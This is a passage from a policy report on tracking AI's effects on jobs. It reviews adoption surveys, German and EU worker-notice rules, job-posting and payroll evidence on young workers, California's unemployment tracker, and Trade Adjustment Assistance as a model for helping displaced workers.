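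National rates understate the share of people who work at firms using AI, because large firms use it more. Willison calculates that 41 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, averaged over the twelve weeks to early October, compared with 23 per cent of those with fewer than five. Surveys of executives give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues, for example, found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the gap between surveys to how they ask the question.

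The Bureau does not ask when a firm started using AI, and its more detailed questions leave a lot unclear. According to Bonney and colleagues, only around 10 per cent of businesses responded to them, although that was still about 117,000. They report that 66 per cent of firms used AI solely to help people with tasks, not to replace or create any. But the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that 51.5 per cent of AI users nationally chose "none of the above" when asked about AI's effect on tasks. The two figures cannot both be shares of all AI users. If the 66 per cent leaves out the "none of the above" group, only about a third of AI users said it solely helped their staff.

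AI companies can see use in far more detail. Chatterji and colleagues linked OpenAI's records to job titles at 1,764 organisations and used software to sort messages by task. Writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses, and early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff. Such records also show how far use lags behind what AI could do. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study of Anthropic's data that found meaningful use in 33 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory perform 94 per cent.

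These records still would not show the insurer's automated claims. OpenAI's study left out personal accounts, competitors' products and the API, which lets a company's own software send work to an AI model. An automated claims system would probably use the API, without any employee sending a message. A handler who sends fifty messages a day may have a secure job while software settles the claims that a colleague used to check.

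### Telling workers before the technology arrives

German employers must already disclose some AI plans to workers' representatives, but not to the state. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer must inform the works council, which employees elect, about planned technical systems and working methods in good time. Since 2021 the Act has explicitly included the use of AI. The employer must provide the relevant documents and discuss the effects on employees early enough to take the council's suggestions into account. The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess AI. An employer that withholds the information risks a fine of up to €10,000.

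A works council also has some power to act on the information. The employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would usually include claims software that records each handler's output. In companies with more than twenty employees, the council can seek a compensation plan if fundamentally new working methods would seriously disadvantage staff. But only a minority of private-sector workers in Germany have a works council, and labour officials receive no records of these consultations, so they cannot combine them across companies.

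The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule, Article 26(7), which requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a regulation published in July postponed this part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Conventus Law's *What You Need to Know*, written before the delay was final, states that employers must comply with the rule regardless of the delay. That is hard to reconcile with the final text, since Article 26(7) is in the postponed part. Separate national duties, such as Germany's, still apply. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still lets member states give workers stronger protection.

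Even when it applies, Article 26(7) will not cover most of the AI that replaces people. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) lists the high-risk workplace uses as recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and dismissal. An employer would therefore have to give notice of a system that assigned claims to handlers, but probably not of one that settled the claims and left the handlers with less to do.

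There is little direct evidence on whether early notice of this kind helps workers keep their jobs or find new ones. The EU rule has not yet applied to anyone. German works councils have both information rights and bargaining rights, and are more common at large firms, so comparing workplaces with and without them would not isolate the effect of notice. Evidence on WARN notices in the United States doesn't settle the question either, because workers who received them knew that layoffs were coming and roughly when.

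### Deployments that cost no jobs

The best argument against deployment reports is that most of them would come from firms that never cut a job. The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.0 per cent reported a decrease, 2.3 per cent an increase and 95.7 per cent no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

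It is not entirely clear how many false alarms this implies, because the 2.0 per cent could refer to all firms or only to those using AI. Palagashvili's similar figure covered only firms using AI. If this one does too, job cuts accompanied AI use at one user in 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the figure as 2 per cent of firms, at a time when 18 per cent used AI. If that means all firms, the rate among users could be as high as one in nine. Either way, slightly more firms said that AI had increased their employment than said it had reduced it.

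Studies of individual workers have also found small effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one that compared workers whose employers had different policies on AI. The study found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and ruled out effects larger than about 1 per cent. That evidence predates the most capable systems. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, who also reported little effect so far but expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Even if the average is that small, some departments could lose half their staff.

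A deployment report by itself shows only that a firm's workers are exposed to AI, so officials should not treat it as a prediction of layoffs. They would do better to use the reports to decide which staffing returns to examine first. Publishing the names of firms that filed could frighten staff whose jobs were not at risk.

Suppose 1,000 firms in a state report a deployment and 40 of them later cut jobs because of it. Officials look for firms whose replacement rate for the affected occupation has halved, and find this at 30 of the 40 and at 96 of the other 960. They now have 126 firms to contact instead of 1,000, but they miss ten of the firms that will cut jobs. About one in four of the firms they contact will cut jobs because of the deployment, compared with one in 25 of all the firms that reported.

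Comparing adopters with similar firms could make later reports more informative. If the comparison showed that insurers lost 5 per cent of their claims handlers in the year after introducing document-processing software, officials could give that figure to handlers at the next insurer that reports using the same software. Officials would have to keep updating the figure, because software bought in 2029 may do far more of the work than software bought in 2027.

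## What job postings and payroll records show without new reporting

Staffing returns and deployment reports would require new laws, but job sites, payroll companies and unemployment offices already hold records on millions of workers. Kertai wants agencies to improve the data they now collect before giving businesses new duties. Existing records reveal a good deal about hiring, but they do not show which employers use AI or for what work. Kertai's position would be a strong argument against a mandate if these records could show AI's effect on jobs as early and as clearly as company reports.

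### How an online advert becomes a statistic

Suppose an insurer wants to hire one more claims handler. It advertises for a "Claims Specialist II" on its own website and two job sites, and a recruitment agency posts a fourth advert without the insurer's name. Companies such as Lightcast and Indeed turn adverts like these into statistics in three or four steps.

1. *Collection.* Software visits job sites and employers' career pages, often daily, and copies each advert with its date.
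2. *Removing duplicates.* The software compares titles, employers, places and wording. It should reduce the insurer's four adverts to one, but it may count the agency's version as a second job because the employer's name is missing.
3. *Occupation coding.* The software matches the title and description to a standard list of occupations. This advert belongs with claims adjusters, but the software might put it under customer service.
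4. *Weighting.* Some industries advertise online more than others, so researchers may scale the counts to match a government survey of job openings. If the survey finds 1,000 openings in insurance and the software has found 800 adverts, each advert counts as 1.25 openings. If the survey finds 1,000 openings in restaurants and the software has found only 250 adverts, each counts as four.

Indeed publishes an index of the number of adverts on its site, with 1 February 2020 set to 100. Job-posting figures can appear within days, usually before the employer has hired anyone, and they include the occupation and place. No US government source offers all of this.

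### What adverts miss

Some employers leave up adverts for jobs that don't exist, to collect CVs or to look as if they are growing, and AI makes these adverts easier to write. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. If AI increases the number of these adverts while reducing hiring, the total number of adverts could stay the same.

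One advert can also cover many hires. A call centre that recruits all year may keep a single advert online even if it cuts its planned hires from forty to ten, and officials counting adverts would see no change.

Employers fill many jobs without a public advert, by promoting their own staff, hiring through friends of employees or recruiting directly from universities. They also rarely advertise for the freelancers they use regularly. Weighting the postings can correct for this only if advertised and unadvertised jobs rise and fall together.

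The number of live adverts also depends on how long each one stays up. An employer that posts ten adverts a month and takes three months to fill each job has about thirty live at any time. If it starts filling jobs in two months, it will have about twenty, even though it is hiring just as many people. Counting new adverts instead of live ones avoids this problem.

Job postings are also a poor guide to AI use. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 6 per cent of Canadian postings mentioned AI in 2025, while 29 per cent of Canadian workers said they used it regularly at work.

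### Why software adverts fell

Indeed's index of US software job adverts, set at 100 in February 2020, was well above 200 in early 2022 and about 65 by mid-2025. An official could therefore report a fall of about 70 per cent from the 2022 peak or about 35 per cent from February 2020.

Neither figure shows how many software jobs disappeared. Suppose a company hires 30 developers a year, 15 to replace those who leave and 15 to fill new jobs. If it stops growing, it will hire only 15, and its job adverts will fall by half even though it has cut no jobs.

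There are four main explanations for the fall, and each predicts something different about its timing and about who should have been affected.

| Explanation | When adverts should start to fall | Who should be most affected | When the fall should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates | Firms that depend on loans or investors | Some time after rates began to come down in September 2024 |
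| Over-hiring in the pandemic | When the boom ended in 2022 | Firms that hired most in 2021 | Once staffing was back on its earlier path |
| Tax treatment of research costs | From 2022 | US research staff, especially at young companies | After Congress changed the rule back in July 2025 |
| AI | From late 2022 or later | Juniors doing work that AI does well, in any industry | Possibly not while AI keeps improving |

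The tax explanation involves large sums. Until 2022 a company could deduct all its spending on software development from the same year's income. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first. A start-up with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' salaries had made no profit, but it owed tax on $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21 per cent rate. The effect faded as deductions from earlier years built up, so it should have been strongest in 2022 and 2023.

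AI cannot have caused the first part of the fall, because employers had already withdrawn many adverts for software jobs by the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher interest rates, the end of the hiring boom and the tax change fit the timing better.

Software job adverts also fell in Canada and Britain, which is some evidence against the tax explanation. But American technology companies employ developers in both countries, and the US rule was even harsher on research done abroad, requiring companies to spread the deduction over fifteen years.

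Raymond and Dillon's comparison of programmers with accountants at the same firms is a better test. Junior software hiring fell after firms became more likely to buy GitHub Copilot, while accountant hiring did not. But technical hiring also fell by a third at firms that never bought Copilot. Interest rates and the end of the boom therefore probably caused most of the early fall in software adverts. AI has probably added to the fall since 2023, mainly for juniors, but the advert counts cannot show by how much.

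### What payroll records show about young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by three Stanford economists, uses anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Its sample is limited to firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched each job title to an occupation, and each occupation to a score for how many of its tasks someone could do in half the time with a language model. They then divided the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

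Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

Shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. The shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

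A 19 per cent shortfall can arise partly from young people switching to less exposed work, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. Suppose 570 of every 1,000 young workers start in exposed jobs, as in the ADP sample, and 57 of them move to less exposed ones. Employment falls by 10 per cent in the exposed jobs and rises by 13 per cent in the others, which produces a shortfall of about 20 per cent although all 1,000 still have work. In fact, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9 per cent. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent.

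The gap came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the exposed ones. Few of the people affected would therefore have appeared in a layoff notice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its AI model, Claude, to separate jobs in which AI mostly does the task from jobs in which it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in the jobs that people used Claude most to automate, but not in those where it mostly helped workers. This is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because it is hard to see why interest rates would affect the two kinds of job differently.

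The series also shows that existing data can take years to yield a warning. ADP already had the records, and young people's employment began to fall behind at the start of 2023, but the first version of the study came out in August 2025. As with Chinese imports, officials could have had the answer years earlier if someone had made the comparison. The Stanford team now updates its main results every month, so the next change should take much less time to notice.

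### What critics dispute

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the AI explanation of the Stanford data is flawed. They point to the rise in interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT's release. Other researchers blame remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners, or a general hiring slowdown, which hurts people who do not yet have a job more than those who do.

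Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much more employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
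| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

Interest rates make almost no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to them comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on software firms. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, which is evidence that neither the tax rule nor the technology boom fully explains it.

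Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, but a similar gap appears among jobs that rarely require a degree.

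Exposed jobs also did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. Compared with the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. A simple return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, after a loss of roughly 13 points, but most of the other 17 points of decline came after ChatGPT's release.

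The size of the gap is less certain for the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a figure not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources gave similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differed most for education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. A state could reasonably use the Stanford series as a warning about young people in office jobs, but not to estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated nationally.

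### Evidence from Europe and Canada

Some European evidence resembles the American pattern. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report found that AI had changed employment mainly through hiring, not by displacing existing workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that researchers have also found less hiring of young people in Britain for jobs exposed to AI. In France there is more evidence about what firms expect than about what has happened. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that some 7,000 firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect.

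Canadian evidence is more mixed. Mehdi and Frenette, of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. In November 2026 the agency found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

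Teenage unemployment provides some support for that conclusion. *The Weakest Link*, a study by the Canadian research centre CSLS, reports that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds exceeded 20 per cent by mid-2026. Most working teenagers have jobs in shops and restaurants, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in exposed and unexposed occupations left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. According to The Logic, a Canadian news site, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The bank warns that AI may not be the only cause.

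Both Canadian results can be right, because a weak economy could have reduced youth hiring everywhere while AI reduced it somewhat further in exposed jobs. In that case, a warning system based only on the total fall in youth hiring would overstate AI's effect, and total employment figures alone would not show it.

### Wage records without occupations

Unemployment insurance wage records are the most complete source of data on American employment, covering about 95 per cent of jobs. They include the small firms that ADP's sample mostly misses, though not the self-employed. Their main drawbacks are that researchers wait four to six months for the linked version and that they don't include workers' occupations.

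Most states do not ask for a worker's occupation in payroll records because they collect the records to calculate taxes and benefits, which depend on pay, not the type of work. Many employers with several sites in a state report all their staff there together, so the records may not show which town lost the jobs.

Researchers can partly work around this by comparing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Tucker at the Census Bureau that used figures from wage records to find a similar decline among young workers in exposed industries. But an industry contains many occupations, so a decline among young insurance workers could involve claims handlers, sales agents or both.

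A few states already collect workers' occupations in their wage records. Alaska has long done so, and Washington began requiring employers to report them in late 2022. At the Senate hearing in July 2026, Palagashvili urged Congress to add occupations to wage records so that officials could see which jobs were growing or shrinking, according to Roll Call.

Adding occupation codes to existing payroll records would probably be the most useful single improvement to the data. A state could then calculate the replacement rate for claims handlers at every large insurer without a new form. It still would not know whether a handler had quit or been laid off, and some codes would be wrong. ADP has no job title for roughly 30 per cent of its sample, and researchers filled some of the gaps from the same workers' other records.

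### California's unemployment tracker

Governor Newsom's executive order of May 2026 gave California's Employment Development Department 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment, based on unemployment insurance data, according to Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI’s Impact* (2026). Twice a year through 2027, the department must also publish a summary of what businesses say about technology and hiring, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The order places no immediate requirements on private employers (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the summaries will depend on which businesses choose to talk.

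The tracker was online by early July. When people claim unemployment benefits in California, they choose their last occupation from a list. The tracker gives each occupation an exposure score and counts claims from occupations in the top quarter of scores, which include software developers and customer service representatives. It publishes the results by region, industry, age and education, but not by individual occupation.

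Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) published the first results in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Occupations highly exposed to AI accounted for 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 per cent in 2017–19, but they found no statistically significant increase statewide. Claims did rise among graduates who had worked in exposed jobs, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, and stayed high through May 2026. Technology firms reversing their pandemic hiring could explain some of this rise, though less convincingly for 2025 and 2026.

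Claims have not surged since. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows the three-month average of highly exposed claims falling by 1.3 per cent in October, to about 49,800 a month. The lab published that figure on 12 November, less than two weeks after the month ended.

The lab also tested whether the tracker could detect layoffs that employers had blamed on AI. TechInformed reports that the lab examined six large employers that announced such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. About 58 per cent of the affected staff claimed benefits within ten weeks of the planned layoff date.

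At that rate, even a large layoff would be invisible in the statewide figure. If a company laid off 1,000 people in exposed jobs, about 580 would file claims, adding roughly 190 a month to the three-month average. Between July and October, that average changed by 500 to 2,300 from month to month. Matching the smallest of those changes would take about 2,600 layoffs, and matching the largest would take about 12,000. A layoff of 1,000 might still stand out in the figures for one region or industry.

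The tracker is weakest for the people the Stanford study found most affected. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim benefits, and neither can many young workers with short employment histories. The tracker's charts also leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because the numbers are too small to be reliable. If employers stopped hiring junior staff but laid off no one, the tracker could make the year look good.

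California may be able to fill some of this gap. California EDD's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes plans to combine the state's employment data with measures of AI exposure. Employment data would reflect drops in hiring that unemployment claims miss, provided the state could also break the data down by occupation.

### What only the firm can supply

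Existing sources do well on cost and reasonably well on speed, but none meets all six tests of a useful warning.

| Test | Job adverts | Stanford payroll series | Wage records | California's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Days after the advert, often before the hire | About six weeks after the month ends | Four to six months after the quarter, once linked | Two weeks after the month ends, but only after a layoff |
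| Coverage | Misses unadvertised jobs | Misses most small firms and all freelancers | Nearly all employees, but not the self-employed | Only people who claim benefits |
| Attribution | None | Suggestive | None | None |
| Place and occupation | Both, with errors | Occupation, but only broad regions | No occupation in most states | Region, but only groups of occupations |
| Extra cost to firms | None | None | None now; some to add occupations | None |
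| Required response | None | None | None | None |

Existing data already show that employers in several countries are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, and officials can follow that trend almost month by month. A rule that only required companies to confirm the trend would add little.

Existing data don't show which employers are using AI for those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, because ADP's records don't name the firms. Even with the names, they would have needed to know when each firm began using AI and for which tasks. They made a rougher comparison between states and found that employment of exposed young workers fell most, by about 19 per cent, where people used Claude most. But those states may differ from the others in many other ways.

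Firms also know about changes that don't show up in hiring or pay until later, such as an insurer's plan to automate two-fifths of its claims next year, its decision to leave the next ten claims handlers' posts empty, or the real reason it stopped using freelancers. The state could learn about the empty posts from a staffing return, but if wage records included occupations, it could see most of the effect without asking. The strongest case is therefore for a much narrower reporting requirement than either New York's bill or the Clarity Act. Firms would have to report the task, the starting date and the share of the work they expect AI to do, and the state would count jobs from records that employers already file.

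## Linking reports to help for workers

The state laws on employer reporting of AI do not give laid-off workers any extra help. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent for giving workers help based on a finding about AI. From 1962 until TAA stopped taking new cases in 2022, federal officials decided whether foreign trade had caused a group of workers to lose their jobs. In the programme's later years, workers who qualified could get training and up to two and a half years of income support.

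### How a petition led to benefits

The process had four steps:

1. *Petition.* Workers had a year after losing their jobs to ask the Labor Department for an investigation, and could also ask when a layoff was only threatened. The Code of Federal Regulations required the petition to name the company and the place where the staff reported to work. For remote workers this was the location they reported to, which settles a question that the WARN Act leaves unclear.
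2. *Investigation.* An investigator in Washington asked the company for confidential records and could subpoena them. Investigators could also question the company's customers to find out whether they had switched to imports.
3. *Decision.* The investigator usually reached one within 60 days.
4. *Claims.* Approval covered everyone laid off from that workplace because of trade, from a year before the petition to two years after the decision. Each worker then applied to the state for benefits.

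Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found that groups of workers had filed 38 per cent of petitions since 1974, companies 36 per cent, and unions and state job centres 13 per cent each. Workers could therefore start an investigation without their employer's co-operation.

The investigator had to decide whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). The law defines this as a cause that is important but not necessarily more important than any other. Suppose a furniture factory lost a third of its sales, and the customers behind half of that loss said they now bought from China. Its workers could qualify even if a recession explained the other half. Under the U.S. Code, when a company's workers qualified, some workers at its suppliers could too.

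Between 2001 and 2016, the median recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in income support. People aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year would have received $5,000 a year.

### The test that almost no one passed

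TAA helped few workers at first because the 1962 law set two strict conditions. Workers had to show that imports had risen mainly because the United States had cut a tariff in a trade agreement, and that those imports were the main cause of their job losses. No group of workers qualified until November 1969, and only about 50,000 workers had qualified by the time a new law took effect in April 1975.

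The Trade Act of 1974 removed the tariff condition and introduced the "contributed importantly" test. Hyman reports that petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and that the department approved about 63 per cent of them. That is more than 120,000 workers a year, some thirty times the earlier rate. Imports also grew enormously, so the new test does not explain the whole increase. But the earlier seven years without an approval show that a strict test of cause can easily defeat a programme's purpose. AI benefits could have failed in the same way if they had used the "in whole" wording that California's legislators considered for layoff notices.

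### An investigator's finding and an employer's statement

California's new AI layoff notice and TAA both ask what caused a layoff, but they leave different people to answer.

| | TAA | California's AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | Workers, unions, employers or state officials | The employer |
| Who decides the cause | A federal investigator | The employer |
| Evidence | Company records and customers' answers | The employer's own judgement |
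| Timing | About 60 days after the petition | 60 days before the layoff |
| Result for workers | Training and income support | No extra benefit |

An investigator can find causes that an employer would miss or prefer not to mention. For example, an investigator who asked an insurer's former customers where they had gone could discover that a rival's use of AI had contributed to the insurer's layoffs. The rule for suppliers in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) could also be adapted for call-centre workers who lose their jobs when a bank replaces the call centre with AI.

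TAA also did not require anyone to decide which individual jobs trade had eliminated. In the earlier example, Birch laid off 100 claims handlers but would have laid off 40 without AI. Under a similar rule for AI, an investigator could find that the software had contributed importantly to the layoffs and approve all 100. This makes sense for benefits, because all 100 are looking for work in an occupation that AI is shrinking, but it would be a poor way to count AI job losses.

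Hyman found that some public investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so similar groups of workers had different chances of getting help. The investigations also took time, and if one began on the day an employer gave 60 days' notice, the decision would arrive at about the time the workers left. In cases of AI layoffs, customers cannot tell investigators how much work a company's software does. Investigators would need records of staff hours before and after the company adopted the software, which a deployment report could supply.

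The Department of Labor could probably handle the caseload if it investigated only layoffs, but it could not investigate every company that started using AI. It received about 84,000 petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) between 1974 and 2016, or roughly 2,000 a year.

The benefits may also have made companies more willing to say why they cut jobs. An employer that petitioned for TAA could get its former staff thousands of dollars in support, and employers filed more than a third of petitions. Workers get nothing if their employer ticks the AI checkbox on New York's layoff notice, and none of the 160 companies that filed notices in the first year blamed AI.

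### Whether TAA helped

Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 per cent of workers offered TAA took it up. If that range held for all approved petitions, only about 16 to 28 of every 100 workers covered by a petition, approved or not, received help. Approval did not ensure that workers heard about the benefits, and most of the income support required them to enrol in training. In places hit by Chinese imports, far more of the extra public money went on disability benefits than on TAA.

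It is hard to measure how much TAA helped the people who used it, because they differed from other unemployed people. Someone who finds a good job in the first month has little reason to start a two-year course. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore make training look less effective than it was.

Hyman avoided much of this problem by comparing workers assigned to lenient investigators with workers assigned to strict ones. The department assigned cases almost at random, so the two groups should have been similar. Suppose lenient investigators approved 70 per cent of petitions and strict ones 50 per cent, and workers with lenient investigators earned an average of $10,000 more over the next ten years. Only a fifth of the workers owed their approval to the choice of investigator, so their average gain would be $10,000 / 0.2 = $50,000.

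Hyman estimated, from data on about 300,000 workers, that retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, then earned more than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. By the tenth year, however, the two groups' annual earnings were the same. The gains faded only in states where training was short, which is part of why Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date. If AI changes jobs faster than trade did, short courses could lose their value sooner.

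In the areas with the highest unemployment, TAA also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The benefits were modest compared with the cost. Hyman estimates an annual return of between zero and 9.1 per cent on the money spent and the earnings workers lost during training, and regards this as a lower bound.

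An evaluation for the Labor Department, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), was much less favourable. It compared participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefits, all of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006.

| | TAA participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Received education or training | 66% | 27% |
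| Average time in education or training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a qualification | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |
| Earnings in the fourth year | $3,300 lower | |

Only 37 per cent of people who trained for a particular occupation under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had found work in it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that three earlier evaluations had also found TAA ineffective, and urged Congress to let it expire.

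Hyman's method is more convincing, because the choice of investigator probably had nothing to do with a worker's prospects. Schochet and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups may have differed in ways they could not measure. Many of the trainees also finished their courses during the 2008–09 recession, when few employers were hiring. When the researchers compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, TAA appeared to raise employment, but not earnings, at the end of the four years. They treat that result as the most favourable plausible estimate.

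Training may have been useful but badly timed for people who lost their jobs just before the recession, which would help reconcile the two studies. Neither study supports promising displaced workers that a course will permanently restore their old earnings. Older workers have even less reason to expect this, because the evaluation found that their earnings losses lasted all four years.

Wage insurance may suit workers displaced by AI better than retraining. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) compared workers on either side of the age limit in Trade Adjustment Assistance and found that eligibility for wage insurance made people more likely to have a job in the short run. It also lets workers start a new job immediately, without first choosing a course that might soon be out of date.

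### How the programme ended

Congress usually renewed TAA when it approved measures to expand trade, partly because help for displaced workers made those measures easier to accept. Richardson's *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974* lists reducing political pressure for protectionism among the programme's aims. The last renewal, in 2015, included an expiry date. New petitions from service workers no longer qualified from July 2021, and the department had to stop approving petitions altogether on 1 July 2022. The House had twice passed bills to extend the programme, but neither extension became law.

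People kept applying, and according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025), 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting in March 2025, and the department could not investigate any of them. They included one for 50 Salesforce workers in Georgia and another for 1,511 Wells Fargo workers in California. Some workers with approved petitions lost their right to help because their employer laid them off after the deadline. As of September 2026, the department still could not accept new petitions.

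A benefit for AI job losses would face a similar political risk if Congress created it as part of a bargain over AI policy. The bargain's supporters might not renew the benefit once the bargain mattered less, even if workers still needed it.

### Help for AI job losses or for every job loss

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more types of worker, and create an allowance for jobseekers outside the system, including gig workers. People displaced by AI could also receive "Transition Wages" while they retrained.

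Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that, under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with the usual maximum of 26. News accounts differ on the limit for retraining support, with some giving 26 extra weeks and others two years. The bill's sponsors are all Democrats, and Republicans controlled the committee when Wyden released it.

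The 8.5 per cent threshold would protect workers poorly against job losses concentrated in a few places or occupations. National unemployment peaked at 6.3 per cent after the 2001 recession and did not reach 8.5 per cent until 2009, when most of the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports had already gone. A threshold based on each state's unemployment rate would work better, but a collapse in one occupation could still fail to trigger it.

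The case for extra help after AI job losses is that some people need more than time to look for a similar job. A waiter whose restaurant closes can often find work at another, but a claims handler may have to learn a new occupation if insurers everywhere need fewer handlers. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI, and an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting. Third Way, a centrist think tank, also supports wage insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs after AI displaces them, according to The Hill.

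Limiting the most expensive help also saves a lot of money. At the October 2026 rate, American employers lay off or dismiss about 19 million people a year. If one in ten of them used a year of support at TAA's median rates, it would cost about $43 billion a year, compared with $540 million in TAA's last budget before it closed.

The need for help doesn't depend on the cause of a layoff. Two claims handlers with the same skills will have equal trouble finding work even if one lost a job to software and the other to an insurer's bankruptcy. A universal benefit would treat them alike and could start without an investigation into the cause. It could also help people whose employers never admitted using AI.

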